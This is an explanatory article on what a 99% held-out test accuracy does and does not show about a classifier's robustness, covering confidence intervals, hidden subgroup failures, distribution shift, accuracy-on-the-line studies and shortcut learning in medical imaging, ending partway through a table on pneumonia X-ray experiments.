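# What 99% test accuracy says about robustness, and how conditions missing from the test go unchecked

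## What a held-out test measures and how much failure 99% can hide

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into categories, such as street photographs with and without a pedestrian. Developers train the model on many examples whose right answers they already know, then run it on a held-out test set, which is made up of examples they kept out of training. The model's accuracy is the share of the test set it gets right.

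Accuracies above 99% are ordinary on some tasks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers used for years to try out new methods, current methods reach about 99.87%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and researchers now consider it too easy and essentially solved. A score like this does not by itself show that a model is robust, meaning that it will keep its performance when the light, weather, camera, place, users or other operating conditions differ from those of the training and test data. In *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning, describes a conversation he has heard too many times. An engineer reports that the model did well on the test set, a product manager answers that it doesn't work for the application, and the engineer repeats that it did well on the test set. Simple arithmetic shows how both can be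 right.

### The random split and its guarantee

A team usually collects one pool of labelled examples, sets a random part aside for testing, and trains the model on the rest. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The split is needed because a model can memorise its training examples, so a high score on them is very little evidence of how well it will do on new ones.

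*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) explains what a held-out test score guarantees. Suppose that every example comes independently from one fixed probability distribution D over inputs and their right answers. The model's true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example from D wrong. We can't observe the true error directly because we don't know D. But each test example works like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with that probability, so the number of errors in the test follows a binomial distribution. We can therefore use the number of errors to work out the range of true error rates that could plausibly have produced it. This works for every kind of model and every D, which is why held-out tests are so useful.

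It does require the developers to settle on the model before they see the test examples. If they try fifty versions on the same test set and report the best, they have selected partly for luck, and the winning score will tend to be too high. It also requires the examples to be drawn independently from D, which Langford describes as the only assumption in his account that nobody can verify.

For a model that gets 9,900 of 10,000 test examples right, the range is narrow. The Wilson score interval, a standard formula for proportions, is

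( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p̂ is the observed accuracy (0.99), n is the number of test examples (10,000) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It runs from about 98.8% to 99.2%. The "95%" describes the method: across many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals built this way contain the true accuracy.

Most textbooks give a simpler formula, p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ), which is unreliable when accuracy is near 100% and cases are few. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that finds 88% of only 30 relevant texts. The textbook interval is 76.3% to 99.6%, while Wilson's is 71.9% to 95.5%. With no errors, the textbook interval has zero width, even though a finite test can't prove that a model is perfect. At 10,000 cases the two formulas agree to a tenth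 of a percentage point, but the difference matters when an evaluator looks at small parts of the test.

The interval of 98.8% to 99.2% accounts only for chance in which examples were drawn. If the team drew another 10,000 examples from the same source, the new score would very probably be close to the old one. The formula has no term for a different camera, a wet road or a hospital in another country. A team with no night images in its collection would compute the same interval from the same number of errors.

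Even for the source it describes, the interval is too narrow when the cases are not independent. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) states independence as a condition for the whole binomial calculation. Suppose the 10,000 examples are video frames, 100 from each of 100 drives. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so a model that fails on one will often fail on the next. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per drive and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a drive. If ρ is 0.1 (an assumed value), the 10,000 frames carry about as much information as 917 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 98.1% to 99.5%. In simulations on texts grouped by author, Anglin found that, besides reducing n, the interval must allow for the limited number of authors. Shuffling single frames rather than whole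 drives also raises the score, because near copies of training frames end up in the test set.

### Subgroups and the kinds of shift

A subgroup is a set of cases that share a property, such as all night images or all patients over 80. Papers also call it a slice, stratum or subpopulation. A distribution shift is any difference between the mix of cases in the data and the mix the model is used on.

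Researchers commonly sort shifts by which part of the probability distribution changes. Here, x is the input, y is the right answer, and p stands for their probabilities in the data. The definitions in the table follow *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), and the house-price example comes from Ng.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
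| Covariate shift | p(x), the inputs | p(y given x), the right answer for each input | A new camera takes grainier pictures of the same streets |
| Label shift | p(y), how common each answer is | p(x given y), how cases of each class look | An icy winter brings more fractures, which look the same as before |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | p(x) | Inflation raises the price of a house with an unchanged description |
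| Subpopulation shift | The weight of each subgroup | The cases within each subgroup | Night images rise from 2% of the mix to 30% |

These categories overlap. A rise in night images is both subpopulation shift and covariate shift, because it changes the inputs. An evaluator also can't always tell afterwards which kind of shift lowered accuracy. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) proposes measures of covariate, concept and label shift, but treats them as exploratory because a finite sample cannot give direct evidence that one particular kind caused a drop in accuracy.

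Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate four mechanisms of subpopulation shift. In the first, a property correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in use, which makes it a shortcut. For example, a model that treats a snowy background as a sign of "wolf" can mislabel a dog photographed in snow. In the second, a property is rare in training, and in the third, a class is rare. In the fourth, a property is absent from training but appears in use. They call handling this last case attribute generalization, and they consider it harder than the others but also more common in real data.

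A random split offers no protection against rarity or absence, because it copies the pool's gaps into both halves. Ng gives the example of a speech recogniser with a high average score and poor performance on British accents. The average stays high because the test set, like the training set, has few British speakers in it. If the product then becomes popular in the United Kingdom, accuracy falls steeply. (Why collectors leave conditions out in the first place is a separate matter.)

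### How much failure fits inside 99%

Divide a test set into subgroups that don't overlap. Let p_g be the share of the test that belongs to subgroup g, and a_g the model's accuracy on it. The overall accuracy A is then the weighted average

A = Σ p_g × a_g

and since the shares add up to 1, the overall error rate is the same kind of average:

1 − A = Σ p_g × (1 − a_g)

No term in this second sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For any one subgroup, p_g × (1 − a_g) is at most 1 − A. Dividing by p_g gives

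1 − a_g ≤ (1 − A) / p_g

with a cap at 1, since an error rate cannot go above 100%. The bound describes the case in which every error in the test falls inside one subgroup. For a test of 10,000 examples and an overall accuracy of 99%, it works out as follows.

| Subgroup's share of the test | Cases | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 5% | 500 | 20% |
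| 2% | 200 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100% |
| 0% | 0 | The test sets no limit |

A model that scores 99% cannot do badly on half of its test cases, or even on a tenth of them, but it can fail every case in a subgroup that makes up 1% of the test. If a subgroup's share of the test is zero, its accuracy is multiplied by zero in the sum, so any accuracy from 0% to 100% on that subgroup gives the same A.

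A higher test score means that any subgroup the model gets entirely wrong must be smaller. At 99.87%, the figure for MNIST, the model can still fail on every case in a subgroup that makes up 13 of every 10,000 test cases. Even at 100%, when the model has made no errors on the test, its accuracy on conditions missing from the test remains unknown.

Subgroups of 1% or less are fairly common. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that blond men make up 1% of CelebA, a collection of face photographs that researchers often use for predicting hair colour. Yang and colleagues count the subgroups in ten datasets of images, text and medical records, and in six of them the smallest subgroup makes up less than 1% of the training data. If a random test split kept those proportions, a model could average 99% on any of the six and still get every example in the smallest subgroup wrong. This is why researchers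 in the field often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any subgroup in the test, alongside the average.

Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 street images, nearly all taken by day.

| | Images | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,800 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Night | 200 | 80 | 60.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 99.0% |

Night images make up 2% of the test, so the upper bound on the night error rate is 50%. The actual rate is 40%. A reader who sees only the bottom row can't tell this model from one that is 99% accurate both by day and by night.

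Now suppose the team deploys the detector somewhere that 30% of the images come from night driving. Using the exact figures behind the table, accuracy becomes 0.7 × 99.8% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 87.9%. The error rate rises from 1% to about 12%, even though the model and its accuracy on each kind of image haven't changed. Each additional ten percentage points of night images lowers accuracy by about four points, so accuracy would be about 79.9% if half the images came from night driving. With only daytime images, it would be 99.8%, better than the test score. Accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the mix of cases, so an accuracy figure is incomplete without the mix.

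If the team had never taken the night images, it would have tested on 9,800 day images, found 20 errors and reported 99.8% accuracy, with an interval of about 99.7% to 99.9%. Leaving out the hard condition would raise the score from 99.0% and make it look more precise. Neither the score nor the interval would show that night images were missing.

The bound is exact for the test set, where the errors have been counted. A bound for the whole source must also allow for chance in the overall score. The true error rate could plausibly be 1.2% rather than 1%, and a subgroup that makes up 2% of the source could then have an error rate of up to about 61% rather than 50%.

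### How far errors concentrate in practice

The bound is an upper limit, so a model's actual failure rate may be lower. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) offer a way to measure how close a model comes to it. They define robustness more narrowly than usual, as performance on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a chosen share of the data. Their method estimates the expected loss (a numerical penalty for errors) for each combination of chosen attributes, such as age and race, ranks the cases by that estimate, and averages over the worst 5% or 20%, for example.

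If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, and the attributes are detailed enough to single out each case, their formula reduces to the bound above. For a 99% model, the worst 2% of the test consists of all the errors plus an equal number of correct cases, so some collection of cases always reaches the bound. But those cases may have no property in common, and then they would never turn up together in deployment. It therefore matters whether the errors are concentrated in a group with a shared property that can become more common, such as darkness.

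A model's errors sometimes concentrate in a small group, though less than is mathematically possible. Li and colleagues tested four kinds of model that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, on data from 4,788 patients. The loss on the worst 5% of patients was as much as six times the average. If all the loss had fallen on that 5%, it would have been twenty times the average.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern for hip fractures. A model had detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, which a radiologist then labelled by type. The model had detected 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the total. It thus missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general. If every fracture it missed had been subtle, the ratio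 would have been about seventeen. With only 38 cases, the detection rate for subtle fractures is uncertain (the Wilson interval runs from roughly 76% to 96%), but its difference from the overall rate was statistically significant.

Errors are much more concentrated in the invented detector than in either medical case, since its night error rate is forty times its average. If a 99% model's errors were only as concentrated as in the two medical cases, its weak subgroup would fail 5% or 6% of the time. This offers only limited reassurance, because there are just two cases and both concern patients who were in the data.

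The average can also hide failures on the cases that matter most. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a second model, which looked for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a visible chest drain and 0.77 on those without. Chest drains treat the condition, and 80% of the positive cases in the test had one. The model therefore did worse on patients who had not yet been treated and were still in danger. Newer models have the same problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes medical imaging systems that perform well on average but fail on clinically meaningful subsets, and the failures do not always match the patient information available to developers.

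An average doesn't show how errors are distributed, so models with equal scores can differ a great deal. Li and colleagues compared four models that classify land use in satellite images. On images from the training years, all four had an accuracy of between 59% and 61%. On later images from Africa, a model that used a network pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions got 38%, while the other three got between 31% and 33%. That model had already done best on the worst-case estimate, which the researchers computed from the older images alone. These accuracies are all far below 99%, so the comparison shows that equal averages can hide a difference, but not how large the difference would be among very accurate models.

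### How many cases a subgroup needs

A test that includes night images may still have too few to measure accuracy at night precisely. In the invented example, the detector got 120 of 200 night images right, which gives a Wilson interval of 53% to 67%. That interval is fourteen percentage points wide, compared with less than half a point for the test as a whole. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns evaluators of language models against the usual normal approximation when they have fewer than a few hundred cases. Even a test of 10,000 can easily contain that few cases of a condition people care about. One alternative the paper sets out is the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which is often wider but guarantees at least the stated coverage.

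The failure rate is easiest to bound for a subgroup on which the model makes no errors. If its true failure rate there is ε, the chance that it gets all n independent cases right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest ε for which that chance is at least 5%. Since (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most e^(−εn), the bound is at most ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. Langford proves this as the zero-error case of his general result.

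Drug-safety specialists call the same formula the "rule of three". If none of the n patients in a trial had a particular side effect, they take 3/n as the upper limit on its risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age band, and n is then the number of patients in the subgroup. If a trial of 3,000 people includes 30 over the age of 80 and no one has the side effect, the upper limit on the risk is 0.1% for the whole trial population and 10% for the over-80s.

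To show with 95% confidence that accuracy on a subgroup is at least 99%, a team needs 299 cases from that subgroup with no errors, since 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. The table lists this and other sample sizes, along with how large a random test would have to be to contain that many cases on average if the subgroup makes up 2% of the source.

| Accuracy to show | Faultless cases needed | Random test size for a 2% subgroup |
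|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 95% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 99% | 299 | 14,950 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 149,750 |

The team in the example had 200 night images. Even if the detector had got all of them right, the test would only have shown that night accuracy was at least about 98.5%. So the test of 10,000 images had too few night images to support a 99% claim about night driving.

A model's true accuracy has to be well above 99% before a team can expect to show 99% this way. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 99% will get through 299 cases without an error only about 5% of the time, compared with about 74% for a model whose true accuracy is 99.9%. A single failure raises the number of cases needed from 299 to 473.

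Claims about several subgroups at once need even more cases. With twenty subgroups and a 5% risk of error on each, at least one bound may well be wrong. A team that wants all twenty bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence can divide the 5% equally among the subgroups, and each subgroup then needs 597 cases without a failure.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to collect enough images of a rare subgroup. A team that deliberately takes pictures at night needs 299 of them, whereas random sampling would need about 15,000 images in total to include that many. This advantage shrinks if the team wants to test every combination of light, weather and camera, because the combinations multiply and so does the number of images needed. The 299 cases must also be independent, and 299 frames from a single night drive are closer to one case than to 299.

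## The view that high accuracy is good evidence of robustness

A team that can't collect 299 faultless cases for every condition it cares about still has to choose a model and decide how far to trust it. On one view, the held-out score is its best guide. People who hold this view argue that a model with a higher score will usually do better in new settings too, that no other single number predicts this as well, and that work that raises the score therefore also raises robustness. Careful proponents don't treat 99% as a guarantee that a model will work for night driving or in a new hospital.

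Theory alone gives little reason to believe this. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, summarise the classical results as an inequality:

| accuracy on D − accuracy on D′ | ≤ d(D, D′)

Here D is the distribution behind the training data, D′ is the new one, and d measures how far apart they are. If they are far apart, the inequality puts almost no limit on performance on D′, so two models with the same score on D could score very differently on D′. The case for the view is empirical, and much of it began with an attempt to check whether a decade of benchmark progress had been real.

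### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs, trucks and ships. Researchers had tuned models against the same public test images for years, so the scores might have been inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets in the same way as the old ones to check this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions. The new test sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

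All the models scored lower on the new images, but their order hardly changed.

| Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, a 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

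A straight line fits the relation between old and new accuracy well. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy is about 1.69 times the old one minus 72.7 points, and on ImageNet it is about 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points. Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. If later models had merely adapted to the old images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones. The larger gains are the study's best evidence for the view, although Recht and colleagues note that they can't rule out a form of adaptation that lowers every model's new accuracy by about the same amount.

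Chance explains little of the drop, about one point either way on 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they tested how much small choices in collecting images affect accuracy. For each candidate image, they recorded the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its category, then built three ImageNet test sets with different average shares. On the set with an average share of 0.73, close to the original images' 0.71, models lost an average of 11.8 points of accuracy. They lost 3.2 points at 0.85 and gained 2.1 at 0.93. All three sets came from the same pool of photographs, and the researchers had removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

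The error rate of the best CIFAR-10 model nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, in a replication meant to change as little as possible. Its new accuracy of 95.5% was well below the confidence interval around its original score, which ran from 98.1% to 98.6%.

### Effective robustness

The rebuilt test sets closely resembled the old ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied larger differences by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, with noise, blur or simulated fog added to existing images. Others were natural, with unmodified images from another source, such as ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in a variety of scenes.

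They began with a problem of measurement. Suppose that model A drops from 80% to 75% in a new setting and model B drops from 90% to 76%. B is still slightly better there, but A has lost much less. To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, Taori and colleagues fit a curve β that gives the accuracy one would expect in the new setting from a standard model with a given original score. A model's effective robustness is whatever it achieves beyond that:

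ρ(f) = accuracy of f in the new setting − β(original accuracy of f)

As a rough illustration, if β is the straight line for ImageNet above, a model with 80% accuracy on the original test should get about 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 71% instead, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

Very few models had much effective robustness. On four natural shifts between datasets, the lines fitted to 78 standard models had r² values between 0.83 and 1.00, where r² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. The researchers also tested 86 models whose developers had used a special method to make them robust. Many of these did well on the synthetic conditions, but that was a poor predictor of how they did on natural ones. The correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test was only 0.24. For adversarial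 attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to cause errors, it was −0.05.

A model can also do better on changed data than its standard test accuracy predicts and still be a poor choice. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on sets of similar video frames. But those built on ResNet-50, a common network, scored on average 8.5 points lower on the worst frames than the same network without that training. A team that wanted the most correct answers would have done better with the ordinary, more accurate model.

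This is why people who hold this view call the held-out score the best single predictor. It predicted performance in natural settings far better than the synthetic robustness tests did, and most methods aimed at robustness did not make models perform better than it predicted. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied collections, which helped some models and not others. One model trained on 300 million extra images dropped 7.5 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test instead of the expected 8.6, while another trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, meaning it did slightly worse than its held-out score predicted. Taori and colleagues still concluded that robustness to natural shifts was an open problem, because nearly all the models performed about as well as their held-out scores predicted, which was well below their accuracy on the original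 test.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues then asked how general the pattern was. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on its own test set against its accuracy on a different one. The points formed straighter lines after a probit transformation, written Φ⁻¹. It turns an accuracy p into the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, 99% becomes 2.33 and 99.9% becomes 3.09. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a tenth of a point can be a large share of the remaining errors. The line is then

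Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

with a slope a and an offset b that differ from one shift to another.

The fits were very close for many shifts, with an R² of 0.995 for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, 0.990 for simulated fog, 0.940 for changed brightness and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a network's settings, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training data moved it along the line. Miller and colleagues conjectured that, for shifts like the one to the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the line predicts to within one point the accuracy of any model trained in the usual way on the original data.

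*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports slopes and offsets for lines of this kind, which show how a score on the original test relates to accuracy in each setting. In the table, CIFAR-10.1 is the test set that Recht and colleagues built, and CIFAR-10.2 is a later reconstruction.

| Score on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Simulated fog | Simulated snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
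| 90% | 80.6% | 75.7% | 80.0% | 75.4% |
| 95% | 87.9% | 83.6% | 87.4% | 83.3% |
| 99% | 95.9% | 93.3% | 95.7% | 93.1% |

As test accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the drop in accuracy from the test to the new settings shrinks from 9–15 percentage points to 3–6, so by this measure the more accurate model is also more robust. But a 90% model makes about 2 to 2.5 times as many errors in the new settings as on its own test, while a 99% model makes four to seven times as many. A team that has planned for one failure in a hundred should expect four to seven, even on these four fairly mild shifts.

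Why should there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on that set is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

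On the probit scale this is a linear function of skill. A model's skill is the same on both tests, so on that scale the two accuracies are linear functions of each other. The slope is √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1), where subscript 1 marks the original test and subscript 2 the new one. A slope below 1, as in all four columns of the table, would mean that the new images vary more in difficulty than the original ones.

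This view depends on the assumption that one number can describe a classifier's skill both on the test and under new conditions. That is plausible if all the classifiers find roughly the same images hard. It fails if one of them recognises wolves by the animal and another by the snow, because they can have equal scores until the snow is gone. Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for a different mathematical model, but they assume that the direction of the shift is independent of what the classifier has learned. They also report that some shifts don't produce a linear relationship between the two accuracies, including the shift to tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital.

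Later work supports the claim about rankings more than the claim about accuracy levels. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could at the same scale, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. Because they retrained the models, this is evidence that the better designs remain better when trained on different data, but it doesn't show how an already trained model would perform in a new setting. Hardt concludes that rankings replicate to a surprising degree while accuracies don't, even between similar datasets. He adds that this stability doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

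*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tests nine recent models that make predictions from tables of data. On three datasets, models that scored higher on data like their training data also tended to score higher on shifted data, though scores typically fell under the shift, by up to 0.060 in AUC. The tendency was weaker among models with similar scores. On a loan repayment dataset, all the models scored between 0.70 and 0.74 without the shift, and the two that did best under the shift had only middling scores without it.

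Differences in accuracy may also mean less at the very top of the scale. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' ImageNet scores with their scores on corrected labels. The two were closely related in the lower-scoring half of the models, but less closely among the best. When few errors remain, some of them are errors in the labels, and a model can gain points by learning the labellers' habits. This matters when choosing between models that score 99.0% and 99.3%.

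### Estimating accuracy without labels

To use the line, a team needs its slope and offset for the setting in question. Estimating them takes labelled examples from that setting, and a team that has those can simply measure accuracy there. Baek and colleagues found a way around this using agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Agreement requires no labels. Across more than 20 shifts, they found that when accuracy falls on a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks does too, with nearly the same slope and offset. When accuracy doesn't, neither does agreement. The basic method has four steps:

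1. Run several networks on the original test set and on unlabelled inputs from the new setting.
2. For each pair of networks, compute the agreement in both places.
3. Put these figures on the probit scale and fit a line through them.
4. Use that line to convert each network's original accuracy into an estimate for the new setting.

A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, was off by an average of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1, 1.3 on the satellite images and 2.1 on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2. Errors of this size matter more for very accurate models. For a model with 99% on CIFAR-10, the agreement line for CIFAR-10.2 gives 95.8% and the accuracy line gives 93.3%, so a team relying on the agreement line would expect about 4 errors in a hundred and get nearly 7.

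If the method's agreement figures don't form a line, the team knows not to trust the estimate. On two datasets where they didn't, the average error was about five points. The team also needs to train only one network, because it can compare snapshots saved during training instead of different networks. But the method works only for neural networks, and *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) found that its estimates are too high when models rely on shortcuts. It also needs inputs from the new setting, so a team with no night images can't use it to estimate accuracy at night.

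### Language models and reworded prompts

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model that has mastered a task becomes robust on it without separate effort. They define robustness narrowly, as giving the same answer to equivalent versions of a question.

The study used 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive, to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine models answered each example in 24 versions. The versions combined two phrasings of the prompt, two or four worked examples, three levels of noise (none, odd characters in place of spaces, or random strings at both ends) and two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. An example counted as consistent only if all 24 answers matched.

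Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across models and datasets. On IMDB, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews, compared with the 33% to 54% the researchers expected by chance. They found a similar pattern in earlier results on ten table-reading datasets, with a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness. They conclude that very high performance on a task suggests a model is ready to be deployed on it, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

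The correlation is strong, but much of it reflects differences between tasks. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, and models can be expected to be less consistent on questions they can't answer. Accuracy was much less informative among models that had all mastered the same task. On IMDB, accuracy varied by two points across models, while consistency varied by thirteen. Some of that spread may be due to chance, since each figure is based on 100 reviews (the Wilson interval for 94 out of 100 is about 88% to 97%).

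The comparison with chance is also easier to beat than it looks, because it assumes that a model's errors are independent across the 24 versions. Under that assumption, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 24 right with probability 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. But real errors tend to occur on the same hard examples. If a 97% model got the same three reviews wrong in every version, its consistency would be 100%, because the measure counts a repeated wrong answer as consistent. In an extreme case from the table-reading results, which use a different measure, the model with the lowest accuracy on a set of financial questions (4%) had the highest robustness score of all fourteen.

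For a team deciding whether to deploy a model, the share of inconsistent answers is more useful. Between 6% and 19% of the reviews got a different answer in at least one version, although none of the changes altered what the review said. A correlation across many models also doesn't guarantee a minimum level of consistency for any one of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, two models from the same developer were one point apart in accuracy, but one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the other on 56%.

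Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, because closed ones would have cost too much, and they warn that the relation may be weaker for other tasks and other kinds of model. They also say that their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks, to models that use tools, or to changes that alter the meaning of the input. That last exclusion covers most of what changes when operating conditions change. The experiment varied how the researchers put the question and how the model sampled its answer, but it used the same reviews throughout, and so the same reviewers and films.

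## The view that a test set cannot speak for what its authors left out

No amount of rewording the same film reviews can show how a language model handles reviews of a kind that the dataset lacks. Many researchers think that held-out tests in general have this limit. They accept that a score of 99% is good evidence about the conditions in the test. They deny that it is evidence about conditions the dataset's authors left out, because models with the same score can behave very differently there. The argument has four steps:

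1. The training and test examples come from one collection, so they share its omissions.
2. Many different rules for choosing an answer fit that collection about equally well.
3. These rules get about the same test score, so the score can't show which of them a model has learned.
4. The rules give different answers in conditions that the collection lacks.

The first step follows from the random split, and the next two are nearly as certain. Two rules that give the same answer to every input the source can produce will have the same accuracy on every test drawn from it, however large, yet they could disagree on every other input. The argument therefore depends mostly on the last step. If the rules that training produces in practice mostly agreed in new conditions, the gap in the test would matter little. The straight lines that Miller and colleagues found suggest that models with equal scores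 do stay close together under some shifts. The evidence for the argument consists of cases in which such models diverge.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this argument in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy example, a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could separate them by at least three features: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, so it had evidently learned position. Testing it on a million more pictures with the original layout would not have revealed this.

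Position is a shortcut here, and real datasets contain shortcuts too. Most photographs of cows show grass, and a network trained on them can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues add that a larger dataset doesn't usually remove the problem, since cows spend most of their time on grass.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) thoroughly studied a shortcut in medicine, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

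The score of 0.931 is misleading even for the hospitals it came from. The model's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In about three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other was at the NIH, so a model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule using only each hospital's pneumonia rate would have an AUC of 0.861.

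A network can easily tell which hospital an X-ray came from. One trained to do so correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. But cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

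Collecting data from a single hospital wouldn't have solved the problem either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

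To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Held-out AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
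| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

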